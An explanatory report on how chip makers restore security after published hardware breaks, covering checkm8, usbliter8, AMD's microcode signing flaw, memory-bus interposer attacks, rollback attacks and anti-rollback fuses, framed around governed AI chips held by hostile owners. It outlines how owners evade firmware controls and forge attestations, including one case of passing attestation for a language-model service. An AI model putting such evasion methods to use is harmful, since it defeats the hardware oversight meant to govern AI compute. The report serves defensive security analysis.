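# Restoring chip security after a published break: firmware updates, anti-rollback fuses and revocation

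## What a class break is and what it takes to recover from one

Many chips restrict what their owners can do with them. A games console's processor runs only games the console maker has approved, and a phone's processor starts only the phone maker's operating system. When someone publishes a way around such a protection, the manufacturer can sometimes restore the protection on devices already in use. It issues corrected firmware, the low-level software a chip runs beneath the operating system and applications. It may also block the older firmware, change keys, and publish lists of devices that other computers should stop trusting. *Renewability* is the ability to make breaking a device difficult again without replacing its hardware.

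More than twenty years ago, makers of media players and television decoders were already working on how to restore security after a published break. The problem has since become relevant to AI policy because of proposals for AI accelerators (processors for training and running large AI models) that enforce or report on rules made by a government or treaty body. Such an accelerator can be called a *governed AI chip*. The hard case is a *hostile owner*, who physically holds the chip and wants its restrictions to fail.

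### Breaking every unit at once

In September 2019 a researcher who goes by axi0mX released checkm8, a program that takes control of an iPhone while it starts up. It worked on Apple's A5 through A11 chips, which are used in every iPhone from the 4S to the X. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) estimated that hundreds of millions of devices were affected.

The flaw sat in the boot ROM, the first code a chip runs, which the manufacturer fixes in the silicon and normally can't change afterwards. The boot ROM begins *secure boot* by checking that the next piece of firmware carries a valid signature from the manufacturer. That piece then checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. An attacker who controls the boot ROM can skip all these checks. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws,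 classed the bug as a use-after-free, meaning that the code keeps using memory after giving it up. Because the boot ROM is read-only, no firmware update can repair the flaw.

Finding the bug took expertise, but afterwards anyone could exploit it with a cable, a computer and a download. Apple recorded some limits in the public register of flaws, under MITRE's *CVE 2019 8900*. The attacker must have the phone in hand, a reboot undoes the changes, and data behind the Secure Enclave (a separate security processor) stays closed to anyone without the PIN or fingerprint. These limits help against a thief, but they do much less against a hostile owner, who already has the device and can run the program again after each reboot.

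Apple's next two generations of chips, the A12 and A13, were not vulnerable to checkm8, but a separate break affecting them appeared in June 2026. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) describes usbliter8, an exploit by researchers at Paradigm Shift that affects the iPhone XS through the iPhone 11 series. The fault is in the USB controller, which, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, has room for three setup packets and moves its memory pointer back by a fixed amount when a fourth arrives. The controller also accepts packets that are too short, so the pointer can move back further than it came forward, and later data is then written outside the buffer. An attacker needs physical access to the phone and a small board built around the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller.

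A *class break* is an attack that, once found, works on every device of the same design with little extra effort. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2017) explains the term with door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock doesn't open the next. A flaw in an electronic hotel lock may let an attacker make one card that opens every door, and if the attacker publishes the software, anyone can do the same. Schneier compares this to the difference between burglaries, which strike one house at a time, and floods, although attackers, unlike floods, study the defences first.

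One reader objected under the essay that class breaks aren't peculiar to computers, since liquid nitrogen and a hammer will open any padlock. But the padlocks still have to be broken one at a time, as the same reader pointed out. That is why it helps to look at the *per-device cost*, what an attacker must spend again on each further device once the attack is known. If F is the cost of finding an attack and c is the per-device cost, breaking n devices costs

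F + c × n.

Anderson (2020) reports in *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his security engineering textbook, that reverse-engineering services in China charged about 30 cents per logic gate and that a typical smartcard has 100,000 gates. A working simulation of the whole chip therefore costs about $30,000. After that, cloning another card of the same type requires only extracting its memory.

Publication removes F for everyone except the finder, but it does not always make c small. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) relays an account of an attack on that console's boot ROM that depends on two precisely timed disturbances of the supply voltage. The first makes the processor skip the set-up of its memory protection, and the second diverts it into data that the attacker controls. No update can fix this either, but anyone repeating the attack has to time the disturbances correctly on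 each console, which is much more work than plugging in a cable.

### Designing for recovery

Cryptography Research, a San Francisco security company, made the clearest early case for renewability. In *Self-Protecting Digital Content*, Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2003) assumed that any protection built into a major standard would attract determined attackers and that some implementations would break, and they wanted systems that could survive this. Their model was the credit card industry, which used insecure magnetic stripes but, by Visa's figures, kept fraud below 0.1 percent of transaction volume by detecting it and responding.

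Kocher and colleagues used the Content Scramble System (CSS), which protected films on DVD, as their cautionary example. Each player left the factory with all the keys and rules it would ever have. If a manufacturer's key was compromised, publishers were supposed to be able to recover by mastering new discs that players with that key could not decode. But the encryption was so weak that attackers defeated this mechanism too, and the only complete repair left was to make every DVD player obsolete. Kocher and colleagues thought the mechanism would probably have failed even with sound encryption, because consumers would not have accepted a major manufacturer's players being unable to play new discs.

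They proposed moving the security code from the player to the disc. The player would contain a simple interpreter and a set of keys, which code on the disc could use but not read. Each film would carry its own program, which would check the player's model, software version and connected outputs to determine whether to decrypt and at what quality. When pirates found a hole, the next film would ship with code to block the attack. The report put the added manufacturing cost at a few cents per player, but conceded that films already on sale would stay more exposed than new ones and that no technology could recall a copy once it was on the internet. Cryptography Research held patents on the approach and wanted to license it, so its optimism should be discounted somewhat, but the diagnosis of CSS doesn't depend on the product.

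Kocher (2007), in *Failing Gracefully*, a talk given four years later, defined renewability as repairing flaws as they occur to restore security after the defences fail. He discussed three ways of coping with inevitable bugs, of which online updates are the most familiar. "Piggybacking" bundles the security update with something the user wants, as the film disc does. Redundancy adds an independent security core to the chip that treats the rest of the chip as hostile, so that one bug doesn't compromise the whole system.

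Redundancy can fail when the redundant parts share a weakness. Kocher gives the example of an important signing key whose custodians had divided it among several hardware tokens to avoid a single point of failure. All the tokens used the same type of battery, and battery failures nearly destroyed the key.

*Code Renewability for Native Software Protection* (Abrath, Coppens and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the effort needed to identify an attack, exploit it by hand and automate it at scale. Renewing the code frequently forces attackers to repeat the identification work and shortens the time in which they can profit from what they find. On this view, a breakable protection can still succeed if it delays attackers long enough or leaves them expecting a loss. That standard suits a film studio, which earns much of its money early, but is less clearly good enough for a treaty.

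### Five conditions

For a manufacturer to recover fully from a class break, five things have to be true together.

1. The flaw lies in code that the manufacturer can change. Both iPhone breaks fail here. Apple corrected the hardware behind usbliter8 in the A14 and later chips, so for an affected phone the only remedy, as PhoneArena's *Two more legacy iPhone processors are affected* relays from Paradigm Shift, is a newer phone. Abrath and colleagues make the general point that a broken hardware defence is typically very hard, if not impossible, to fix.

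2. The patch reaches the device. Kocher's talk put it bluntly: "Attacker wins if updates blocked." An attacker can overwhelm the update servers, cut the channel, or take over the device and disable the component that installs updates. Kocher also distinguished products whose users may cooperate from products whose users may be adversaries, such as game systems and television decoders. A hostile owner will decline the patch unless refusing it costs something, which is the reasoning behind expiring licences (signed permissions that let a named chip run for a limited time or amount of work).

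3. Old firmware can no longer run. Last year's flawed version still carries a genuine signature, so secure boot on its own will accept it. Anderson gives this warning about FPGAs, chips whose circuit layout loads from a file: if the design allows rollback, customers may escape an upgrade by replaying the old file. The usual defence is an *anti-rollback counter*, a stored minimum version number that can only rise. Manufacturers often build it from *fuses*, bits on the chip that can be programmed once and never reset. A remote party can also ask for an *attestation*, a signed statement by the chip about its identity and firmware version, and refuse to deal with a chip that is out of date.

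4. Secrets already taken become useless. A patch closes the hole through which a key leaked, but the thief keeps the key. If it is the key that signs attestations, he may be able to make a broken chip pass for a patched one. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* reports an alleged leak of keys that Sony burns into the console's processor. If the leak is genuine, Sony can put different keys into consoles it has yet to build and can do nothing about the ones it has sold.

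5. The new version is not broken as easily. Kocher listed this among the things that are very hard to judge about a fix: attackers may only have to tweak their method. Pay-television companies learned as much in the 1990s, when they switched subscribers' smartcards to fresh keys over the air and pirates, in Anderson's account, found a way to read out the whole memory. Even new silicon is no guarantee. The A12 and A13 were immune to checkm8 and still ended up with an unpatchable boot ROM exploit.

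If any one condition fails, meeting the others may not be enough. Even a perfect patch does little if the owner can reinstall the old firmware, and an anti-rollback counter doesn't help if the bug is in the boot ROM that reads it.

### A worked example with 10,000 chips

As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 governed AI chips are in use and the only known way to defeat their restrictions is a laboratory attack that costs $20,000 per chip. Someone then spends $2 million looking for a firmware flaw and finds one that costs $50 per chip to exploit. Breaking n chips this way costs the finder $2,000,000 + $50n in total, compared with $20,000n in the laboratory. The firmware attack is therefore cheaper for 101 chips or more, and breaking all 10,000 costs $2.5 million instead of $200 million.

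Once the method is public, nobody else has to pay the $2 million. The table shows what a new attacker faces, assuming that a successful patch leaves only the laboratory attack.

| Situation | Cost of the next chip | Cost of all 10,000 | Chips broken for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | $20,000 | $200 million | 50 |
| Method public, no patch | $50 | $500,000 | 10,000, with half the money left |
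| Every chip patched | $20,000 | $200 million | 50 |
| 80% patched, 20% never | $50 for 2,000 chips, then $20,000 | $160.1 million | 2,045 |

In the last row, the average of $16,010 per chip, about 80 percent of the original figure, overstates the recovery because attackers start with the cheap chips. The 2,000 unpatched chips cost $100,000 altogether, while the same number would have cost $40 million before the break. A newcomer with $1 million gets about forty times as many chips as under a complete patch.

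The row for a complete patch also assumes that nobody adapts the old attack to the new firmware. If somebody can do that for $100,000, and applying the attack still costs $50 per chip, all 10,000 chips can be broken again for $600,000.

With an 80 percent patch rate, the practical loss depends heavily on who owns the 2,000 unpatched chips. If they belong to careless operators with no interest in evading the rule, the loss may be close to nothing. If they sit in one data centre whose owner refused the patch on purpose, that owner has 2,000 unrestricted chips for $100,000.

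## Signed firmware updates and the parts they cannot reach

Somebody has to write, sign and deliver a patch before an owner can accept or refuse it. AMD's fix for a flaw in its Zen processors that Google's security team reported in September 2024 illustrates these steps. The flaw concerned *microcode*, the internal instructions a processor uses to carry out the commands of ordinary programs. Manufacturers can partly replace microcode after sale.

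### From the signing key to the running chip

AMD's engineers first had to write the correction, and then AMD had to sign it. To sign firmware, a manufacturer computes its *hash*, a short fingerprint that should be practically impossible to reproduce with a different file. It then uses a private key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. In a typical scheme the update carries the signature and the matching public key, and the chip holds a fingerprint of the genuine public key where nobody can alter it. If m is the firmware, s the signature, pk the public key that comes with the update, H the hash function and h the stored fingerprint, the chip should run m only if

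H(pk) = h and Verify(pk, H(m), s) = true.

The comparison with h shows that the public key belongs to the manufacturer, and the Verify function shows that someone with the matching private key signed this exact firmware. If the manufacturer loses the private key, it can't issue updates.

AMD gave the fix to computer and board makers, each of which had to release its own update to the BIOS, the board's start-up software, SecurityWeek reported. AMD dates most of its server packages to mid-December 2024 but set May 2025 as the target for one line of embedded processors. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) has more than thirty entries for affected boards, each with the BIOS version to install. When AMD later found that its Zen 5 chips also needed the fix, board makers again had to add it to the BIOS of every model and test the result. According to Tom's Hardware's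 *AMD patches critical Zen 5 microcode bug*, at first only MSI had an update out, and only for some of its boards, so owners of other brands had to wait.

Next, the owner writes the new BIOS image to a flash memory chip on the board and restarts the machine. Until then the old code keeps running, so a hostile owner can block the update by doing nothing. At start-up the processor checks the signature and loads the new microcode.

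Customers who rent a virtual machine under SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for shielding it from the cloud operator, can check the chip's patch status in its attestation report. On some platforms, the report shows this only after a separate firmware update for the security processor. Customers also have to read the report and stop using the machine if the patch is missing.

Server boards carry other processors with their own firmware, and some have much weaker update paths. *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) examined the management controller on a Supermicro board, a small computer that lets administrators control the server even when its main processor is off. The controller's firmware signing was faulty, and its upgrade process required no authentication. An attacker with administrator rights on the server could use the controller to change the main processor's supply voltage and corrupt computations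 inside SGX, Intel's technology for protecting code and data from the machine's own operator. SGX attestation did not cover the controller's firmware, so a remote party would have seen nothing wrong. Supermicro told the researchers that its next generation of boards has secure boot for the controller and filters the voltage commands.

### What a patch can change at each layer

| Where the flaw is | What a patch can do |
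|---|---|
| Application firmware | Repair it |
| Security-processor firmware | Repair it, provided the chip still checks what that processor loads |
| Microcode | Repair many flaws, and switch off some dangerous functions of the circuit |
| Boot ROM | Normally nothing, unless changeable code can override the faulty routine in time |
| Fused keys | Leave them as they are, but sometimes stop relying on them |
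| Circuit behaviour | Sometimes avoid it, usually by giving up a feature or some speed |

Flaws in the upper layers have a fairly good record of being fixed. *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (Nilsson, Nikbakht Bideh and Brorsson, 2020) sorts the known attacks into seven categories. For most of them, Intel had issued microcode patches or application developers could add their own defences. The survey also mentions a study that found vulnerabilities in every open-source SGX toolkit it tested. A bug in a toolkit affects all the programs built with it, but developers can correct the toolkit and rebuild the programs.

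Security processors also run updatable firmware, so a manufacturer can patch an ordinary bug in it. The patch is less useful if an attacker can make the processor load different firmware. Chen and Oswald describe earlier work in which researchers disturbed the supply voltage of AMD's security processor and got it to run their own firmware. The researchers extracted memory encryption keys and the secrets used to prove the chip's identity. An attacker with those secrets no longer needs lasting access to the machine.

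Circuit behaviour is the hardest to classify, because a patch may block one route to a physical weakness and leave others open. A processor that gets too little voltage makes mistakes. In the Plundervolt and V0ltPwn attacks, researchers lowered the voltage from software to corrupt SGX computations. Intel responded with a microcode update that disabled this software control, and remote parties could confirm the change by attestation. The processor still made mistakes at low voltage. The VoltPillager attack reached the voltage regulator through two wires on the board, and Chen and Oswald reached it through the management controller without touching the machine. Intel's update was worth having because it closed the easiest route, but it did not fix the underlying weakness.

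### checkm8 and the code that runs first

The Register's *Love jailbreaks?* (2019) quoted axi0mX describing checkm8 as a "permanent unpatchable bootrom exploit". The description has held up because every update Apple can send runs after the flawed code. The first release supplied only the opening steps needed to start a modified operating system, and Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) predicted that others would soon build the rest.

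Apple can still patch everything above the boot ROM. The iPhone 11 is vulnerable to the newer usbliter8 exploit, yet TechSpot reports that it runs iOS 26 and will receive iOS 27. These updates protect owners against remote attackers but do little to stop an owner who wants to bypass Apple's controls, because, according to The Hacker News (2026), usbliter8 finishes in under two seconds, before any of Apple's signed code loads. Besides replacement, the article recommends restricting where the devices can be plugged in, which a hostile owner has no reason to do.

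Severity scores can understate the threat from a hostile owner, who has local access to the device from the day of delivery. CERT/CC gave checkm8 a base score of only 5.6 out of 10, on a scale that gives attacks a lower score if they require local access.

usbliter8 depends on a fault in a USB controller designed by Synopsys, which makes it sound like a pure hardware problem, but code could have contained it. The older A11 chip escapes because its USB driver resets the controller's memory address after every packet. From the A14 on, Apple appears to have configured a separate memory guard correctly. Apple could presumably have sent either correction to A12 and A13 phones as a patch, had the code in question been anywhere except in the boot ROM.

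### A broken signature check that AMD could repair

AMD's flaw was also in read-only code. According to the company's bulletin, it was in the processor ROM routine that checks microcode patches before loading them.

The cause was a poor choice of H in the formula above. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) reproduces Google's explanation that AMD used a function called CMAC. CMAC works well between parties who share a secret key, but anyone who knows the key can construct a different file with the same fingerprint. Every Zen processor must contain the same key for the check to work, so reading it out of one chip compromises all the others. Google's researchers also noticed that the key in an old Zen 1 chip was an example key from a publication by NIST, the US standards institute, and that AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4.

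As a result, both halves of the check failed. The researchers could produce their own public key with the same fingerprint as AMD's, and they could write microcode to which an existing AMD signature applied. According to Google's advisory, posted on Openwall (2025), an attacker needs administrator rights on the machine. However, heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability* points out that technologies such as SEV exist to keep administrators out. Google relies on SEV to synchronise its users' passkeys.

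AMD could not change the key in chips it had sold, so its fix stopped relying on that key. New microcode replaces CMAC in the check with a secure hash function. An accompanying update to the AMD Secure Processor, a separate security core, ensures the new check is in place before the main cores can try to load tampered microcode. The old routine is still in the silicon, but updatable code now overrides it. Apple had no comparable code that could run before its boot ROM.

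AMD warned that machines with an older BIOS would hit a processor fault if they tried to load later microcode while running, so operators had to update the BIOS first. On the mailing list where the news broke, one reader asked whether an attacker could go back to the old version. Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers, replied that he wasn't sure yet because AMD had only just let him see the patch.

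As of June 2025, AMD had received no reports of real attacks, according to MiTAC Computing's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025). But researchers continue to use the flaw on their own machines. Kollenda's conference talk *The Angry Path to Zen* presented tools for writing custom microcode and noted that unpatched systems still accept it. This use is harmless, but it depends on owners choosing to keep their chips vulnerable, which AMD's patch does not prevent.

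### Attacks on the memory bus

SGX and SEV are *trusted execution environments*, which encrypt a program's data in memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory modules.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers, including Intel attestation keys |
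| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel keys behind SGX and TDX attestation; signing keys inside an AMD-protected virtual machine |

TDX is Intel's newer technology for protecting whole virtual machines. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the attack equipment for *TEE.fail* from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Its low price surprised people because earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

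WireTap and TEE.fail work because the memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An observer who sees enough of this text can work out which values it stands for. Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to a trade-off between the strength of the encryption and the amount of memory it covers. SGX on Intel's earlier desktop chips had stronger memory encryption but covered only 512 MB, and Intel accepted weaker encryption on servers to cover up to 1 TB.

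Intel told the researchers that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine in current processors. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM team likewise confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix that vulnerability. Software fixes had worked against the team's previous attack, BadRAM, in 2024. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says Battering RAM exposes the hardware design those fixes left in place.

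Intel offers a partial defence, an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. It helps against Battering RAM, which misdirects the processor's memory accesses. TEE.fail, however, only observes memory traffic, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists both processor families among the platforms the attack extends to.

Intel and AMD both regard such attacks as outside what their products promise. Intel said that TEE.fail did not change its position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations. This position is defensible for a well-guarded cloud data centre, where the customer worries more about hackers and curious administrators than about physical tampering, but it doesn't help when the operator is the adversary. Chuang and colleagues found that some blockchain services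 face this problem because they let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is located.

A false CPU attestation also undermines the attestation of Nvidia GPUs, SecurityWeek explains, because Nvidia's system for protecting GPU workloads depends on a protected virtual machine on the CPU. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own, then ran a language-model service that passed the checks without any protection. A government that relied on such an attestation to learn where a model was running, or on what hardware, would have received a wrong answer even though the signature was valid.

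The attack can also cost less per machine than the equipment price, because the interposer is reusable and a single extracted Intel key can sign false attestations for any CPU. One physical attack can therefore serve a whole data centre for as long as verifiers accept the key. An attacker may even have stolen the key before the owner bought the processor. Elod, in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, asked Intel how to restore trust in a processor whose key might have been stolen months before installation.

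Since a patch can't reach the encryption engine, the proposed remedies mostly concern physical custody of the machines. Intel advises anyone who relies on an attestation to find out how well the machine is guarded, and says owners can use platform certificates to show which machines they control. Several blockchain projects are introducing location checks or lists of approved processors, both of which require someone trustworthy to watch the building where the machines are kept.

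### How attackers learn from patches

A patch protects the machines that install it, but it also helps attackers find the flaw in machines that don't. Most of the code is usually identical, so an attacker who compares the old firmware with the new has only a few routines to study. If one of those routines now checks the length of an incoming message, the old version probably didn't. Encrypting the firmware makes comparison harder while the key stays secret.

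This worried Google in the AMD case. In January 2025, before the planned disclosure, Asus mentioned the fix in the release notes for a beta BIOS. Ormandy wrote to the mailing list that this BIOS contained the only public copy of the patch and that people elsewhere were already discussing how to extract it. Asus deleted the mention within a day or so. Google disclosed the vulnerability on 3 February, about seven weeks after AMD had given the fix to its customers, but held back the full details and tools until 5 March to give users time to update.

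A patch lowers the cost of finding the attack, which is F in the earlier formula. In the invented example of 10,000 chips, searching from scratch cost $2 million and was cheaper than the laboratory attack only for someone who wanted to break at least 101 chips. If comparing the two firmware versions reveals the flaw for $50,000, the firmware attack is cheaper for anyone who wants to break at least three, provided the owner has kept those chips unpatched. Small evaders who could never have paid for the original research can afford this.

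AI systems that read machine code well should reduce the work of comparing patches and finding new flaws. Manufacturers can use the same tools, and they have an advantage before release because they can search the source code before anyone else sees the product. This search doesn't help chips already sold. For a boot ROM, it may be the most valuable use of such tools, because nobody can correct the code after production.

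Defenders can respond less effectively once a chip has been released. AMD needed about twelve weeks from Google's report to get a fix to its customers, and AI might well shorten that part. Some board makers then spent months fitting the fix to each model and testing it. Attackers can skip that step and use an exploit as soon as it works, since they lose little if it fails on some machines.

### When someone steals the signing key

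If a thief copies the manufacturer's private key, the thief's firmware passes both tests in the formula and the chip runs it as genuine. The check works as designed, so there is no bug to correct. AMD's faulty check gave Google's researchers almost the same power, but AMD could fix it by changing H. After a theft, the manufacturer has to change h, the fingerprint of the key that the chip accepts, and h is often stored in the boot ROM or in fuses, which an update cannot rewrite. Some designs have room for spare keys and a way to disable a compromised one, but a chip without a spare will accept the thief's firmware for as long as it is in use.

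A stolen key is especially useful to a hostile owner, who can install the false update like any other, without hacking. The owner can do this on every chip in the data centre, with no more work per chip than routine maintenance. Someone attacking other people's chips still has to get the firmware onto them. Once installed, though, the firmware can reject all later updates, which locks out the manufacturer.

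Malicious firmware can also destroy hardware. Chen and Oswald used the poorly protected management controller on their test server to raise the processor's supply voltage to as much as 2.84 volts, above its specified maximum of 1.52, and permanently ruined it. If a fleet of governed chips shared a signing key and let firmware control voltage, a hostile state might be able to do the same on a much larger scale.

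Even if nobody steals the key, an employee may get a malicious version signed, or an intruder may send one to the signing system under an employee's name. Keeping the key in a tamper-resistant device prevents copying but doesn't stop the device from signing the wrong file. Manufacturers can require several people to approve each signature and publish a log of everything they sign, so that outsiders notice an unannounced version. Extra custodians also add ways to lose the key, as nearly happened with the hardware tokens that had identical batteries.

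## Fuses and counters that block a return to old firmware

Old firmware that a manufacturer has signed still passes secure boot after a newer version is released, even if the signing key is safe. If version 5 fixes a flaw in version 4, an owner who wants the flaw back only has to copy version 4 onto the device and restart. This is a *rollback attack*, or downgrade attack.

*Downgrade Attack on TrustZone* (2017) described a downgrade attack on phones. TrustZone is a protected area of the phone's processor that runs small signed programs. An attacker who already controlled the operating system could replace one of these programs with an older version and then use a bug that the phone maker had fixed.

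Returning to old firmware can defeat a restriction the manufacturer added later, even if the old version has no bug. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes firmware that makes an AI chip depend on a licence, and it points out that an owner could avoid this requirement by loading signed firmware from before the licensing feature existed.

### AMD's first encrypted-virtualisation chips

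AMD's first Epyc server processors, the "Naples" series, offered SEV protection for virtual machines but had no defence against firmware rollback. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (Buhren, Werling and Seifert, 2019) describes how an operator could exploit this.

Researchers attached a logic analyser to the flash chip that holds the firmware, recorded which files the security processor read at start-up, and altered the files one at a time. When they changed AMD's public key, the processor stopped reading. When they changed the security processor's operating system, the processor loaded a spare copy, and when they changed the spare too, the machine reset. So the boot ROM checked signatures. However, the operating system's check of the components it loaded was faulty, and the researchers used the flaw to run modified SEV firmware. This let them read the private endorsement key, which SEV attestation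 depends on, from three processors. Signatures made with the stolen keys passed verification against AMD's certificates.

AMD had already released a fix, but the chip would install any version AMD had ever signed, so an attacker could put the flawed version back on a patched machine. AMD couldn't change the boot ROM, but it told Buhren and colleagues that an update could change fuses so that the chip trusted a different public key. That would have shut out all the old versions. The researchers looked at ten firmware files from five board makers and found no sign that AMD had done this.

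They proposed three attacks:

- An operator with one stolen key can pretend to run SEV on a machine that doesn't have it, and read whatever the customer sends.
- A rogue administrator with one stolen key can pose as the destination of a migration and decrypt a virtual machine exported from a fully patched server. The customer's policy has to allow migration, as many do in practice.
- An attacker can reinstall the old firmware, modify it to ignore the customer's ban on debugging, and read the virtual machine's memory directly.

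The stolen key can come from any SEV processor, so the first two attacks take almost no work per device. Even the debugging attack may not require physical access to the server, because an attacker can often install firmware through the board's normal update mechanism.

Changing the public key would not have fixed everything, because a stolen endorsement key stayed valid for the life of the processor and customers had no reliable way to see which firmware was running. Buhren and colleagues proposed deriving the endorsement key partly from the firmware version, so that old and new firmware would have different keys. AMD's server would issue a certificate for each version and could stop issuing them for flawed versions. Customers would state the lowest version they accept, and the source machine would enforce that minimum during migration.

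Under this design, the operator could still load old firmware, but customers would not trust it. That protection is enough for a cloud customer, who can withhold data. But a government that wants a restriction to hold on a chip running in isolation needs the chip itself to block old firmware.

### The boot check

To refuse old firmware, a chip needs an anti-rollback counter and a short routine at start-up. If m is the stored minimum and v is the version of the firmware waiting to run, the routine is:

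1. Read m from the counter.
2. Verify the signature and read v from the signed part of the file.
3. If v < m, refuse to run the firmware.
4. If v ≥ m, run it.
5. If v > m and the firmware has started successfully, raise m to v.

The version number has to be under the signature, because otherwise the owner could relabel version 4 as version 5.

The chip raises the minimum version only after the new release has run successfully, so that a bad update doesn't disable the device. Suppose a release works in the laboratory but crashes on one model of board. If the chip had already raised the minimum, it would reject the old version and crash on the new one. Android's instructions for phone makers use this order for phones that keep two copies of the operating system. An update goes into the spare copy, and the phone raises the minimum only after marking that copy as successful, for instance at the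 next restart. Until then, it can fall back to the old copy.

A manufacturer can also allow owners to return to a few older versions. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* covers Caliptra, an open design for a security block inside larger chips. It lets a release with version number 10 request a minimum of only 7, so owners can go back to versions 7 to 9 if something goes wrong. Only boot ROM code burns the fuses that record this minimum, and it does so before any changeable firmware runs, so an attacker who takes over the later firmware can't choose the value.

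A hostile owner can exploit the delay before the minimum, m, rises. If the device raises m only after a successful start, the owner may be able to interrupt every start before that point, unless the new firmware does no useful work until m has risen. An owner who never installs version 5 also never raises m. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests asking owners to raise the counter when they first install the licensing firmware, and raising it in the factory on new chips. Only the factory step works without the owner's cooperation.

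### One fuse per step

A burned fuse stays at 1, which limits how a chip can write numbers.

In *thermometer encoding*, the value is the number of burned fuses, so 32 fuses allow 32 increases. Binary encoding is more compact, since N fuses can hold any value up to 2^N − 1, or 127 for 7 fuses. But fuses can't store a binary count that goes up by one each time, because a burned fuse can't be reset. Going from 1 (001) to 2 (010) would mean clearing the last bit, so the next value the chip can reach from 1 is 3 (011). Every increase burns at least one new fuse, so 7 fuses allow at most 7 increases under any encoding. Binary therefore makes sense mainly for a value that is written only once.

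Power can also fail during a write. If a factory is writing 6 (110) and only one of the two fuses burns, the chip holds 2 or 4 and will accept firmware it should refuse, so someone has to read the value back. Raising a thermometer counter by one step burns only one fuse, so there is no wrong value in between. If a larger jump stops halfway, the next boot burns the remaining fuses.

Error-correcting codes, a common protection for stored numbers, don't work for these counters because the check bits would have to change with every increase. CHIPS Alliance recommends using three copies of each thermometer fuse and counting a step as burned if any copy reads 1, because fuses are far more likely to get stuck at 0 than to flip to 1 by themselves. Thermometer counters need many fuses even without copies. Microchip describes one that uses 255 fuses for a value that would fit in 8 binary bits.

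Nvidia uses both encodings in DRIVE, its computing platform for vehicles. Nvidia's *Ratcheting* lists separate fuses for Nvidia and for the equipment maker that buys the chip. Nvidia sets its fuses in binary, while the equipment maker's fuses use thermometer encoding and can change in the field.

| Firmware | Nvidia's fuses | Field fuses |
|---|---|---|
| First boot stage (MB1) and SC7 firmware, sharing one counter | 7 bits, values 0 to 127 | 32 bits, values 0 to 32 |
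| MTS firmware | 7 bits, values 0 to 127 | 32 bits, values 0 to 32 |
| Each of three Falcon controllers | 2 or 3 bits, values up to 3 or 7 | 16 bits, values 0 to 16 |

Chips rarely have enough fuses to give every piece of firmware its own counter. On Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers for robots and other embedded devices, one configuration file has its own counter of 128 fuses and lists the minimum versions for the later components. Nvidia's *Rollback Protection* gives the example of someone who installs version 3 of the start-up firmware and then tries to return to version 1. The module stops booting because the minimum listed in the file is still version 3. However, raising the minimum for any component requires a new version of the file, which uses up one of the 128 fuses that all the components share.

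### What the DRIVE ratchet means for chips already sold

A DRIVE chip adds the number in Nvidia's fuses to the number in the field fuses to get the minimum firmware version it will accept. Suppose Nvidia repairs a serious flaw in the first boot stage and labels the repaired firmware version 1. It can burn a 1 into its own fuses on every chip it makes from then on, and those chips will reject version 0 from the start. Nvidia burns these fuses on the production line and software cannot program them, so a chip already in a car keeps a 0 there permanently. Its minimum can reach 1 only if someone installs the new firmware and the start-up software then burns a field fuse.

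The start-up software skips that burn unless the equipment maker has burned a separate opt-in fuse. If the supply voltage or temperature is out of range, the software also skips the burn, continues booting, and tries again at the next boot. Because the chip has two boot chains, the software uses the lower of their version numbers, so the minimum version doesn't rise until both chains have the new firmware.

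These choices are sensible for a car, which has to start reliably. On a governed AI chip, each could help a hostile owner keep the counter low, most simply by leaving old firmware in the second boot chain. The designer would probably have to make such a chip stop working until the fuse burn succeeds. The documentation covers vehicles, so Nvidia's data-centre GPUs may behave differently.

### Keeping the counter outside the processor

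Fuses run out, so designers often keep frequently changing data elsewhere.

| Where the counter is | How many increases | What a hostile owner can try |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip fuses | Often 16 to 128 | Block the burn or disturb the read |
| Separate security chip | Depends on its memory | Tamper with the wires to the processor, or reset the chip |
| External flash with replay protection | About 4.3 billion | Suppress or forge messages |
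| Ordinary external flash | No fixed limit | Write back an old copy |

A separate security chip has its own protected memory, so an owner can't simply overwrite the number. Its weak point is the exposed connection to the processor. The *trusted platform module* (TPM) guards encryption keys and counts wrong PIN entries, and many recent PCs avoid the exposed connection by running it as firmware inside the processor. But the firmware TPM keeps its records on the board's flash chip. The processor encrypts and authenticates these records, so the owner can't read or edit them, but can still save the whole encrypted file and restore it later.

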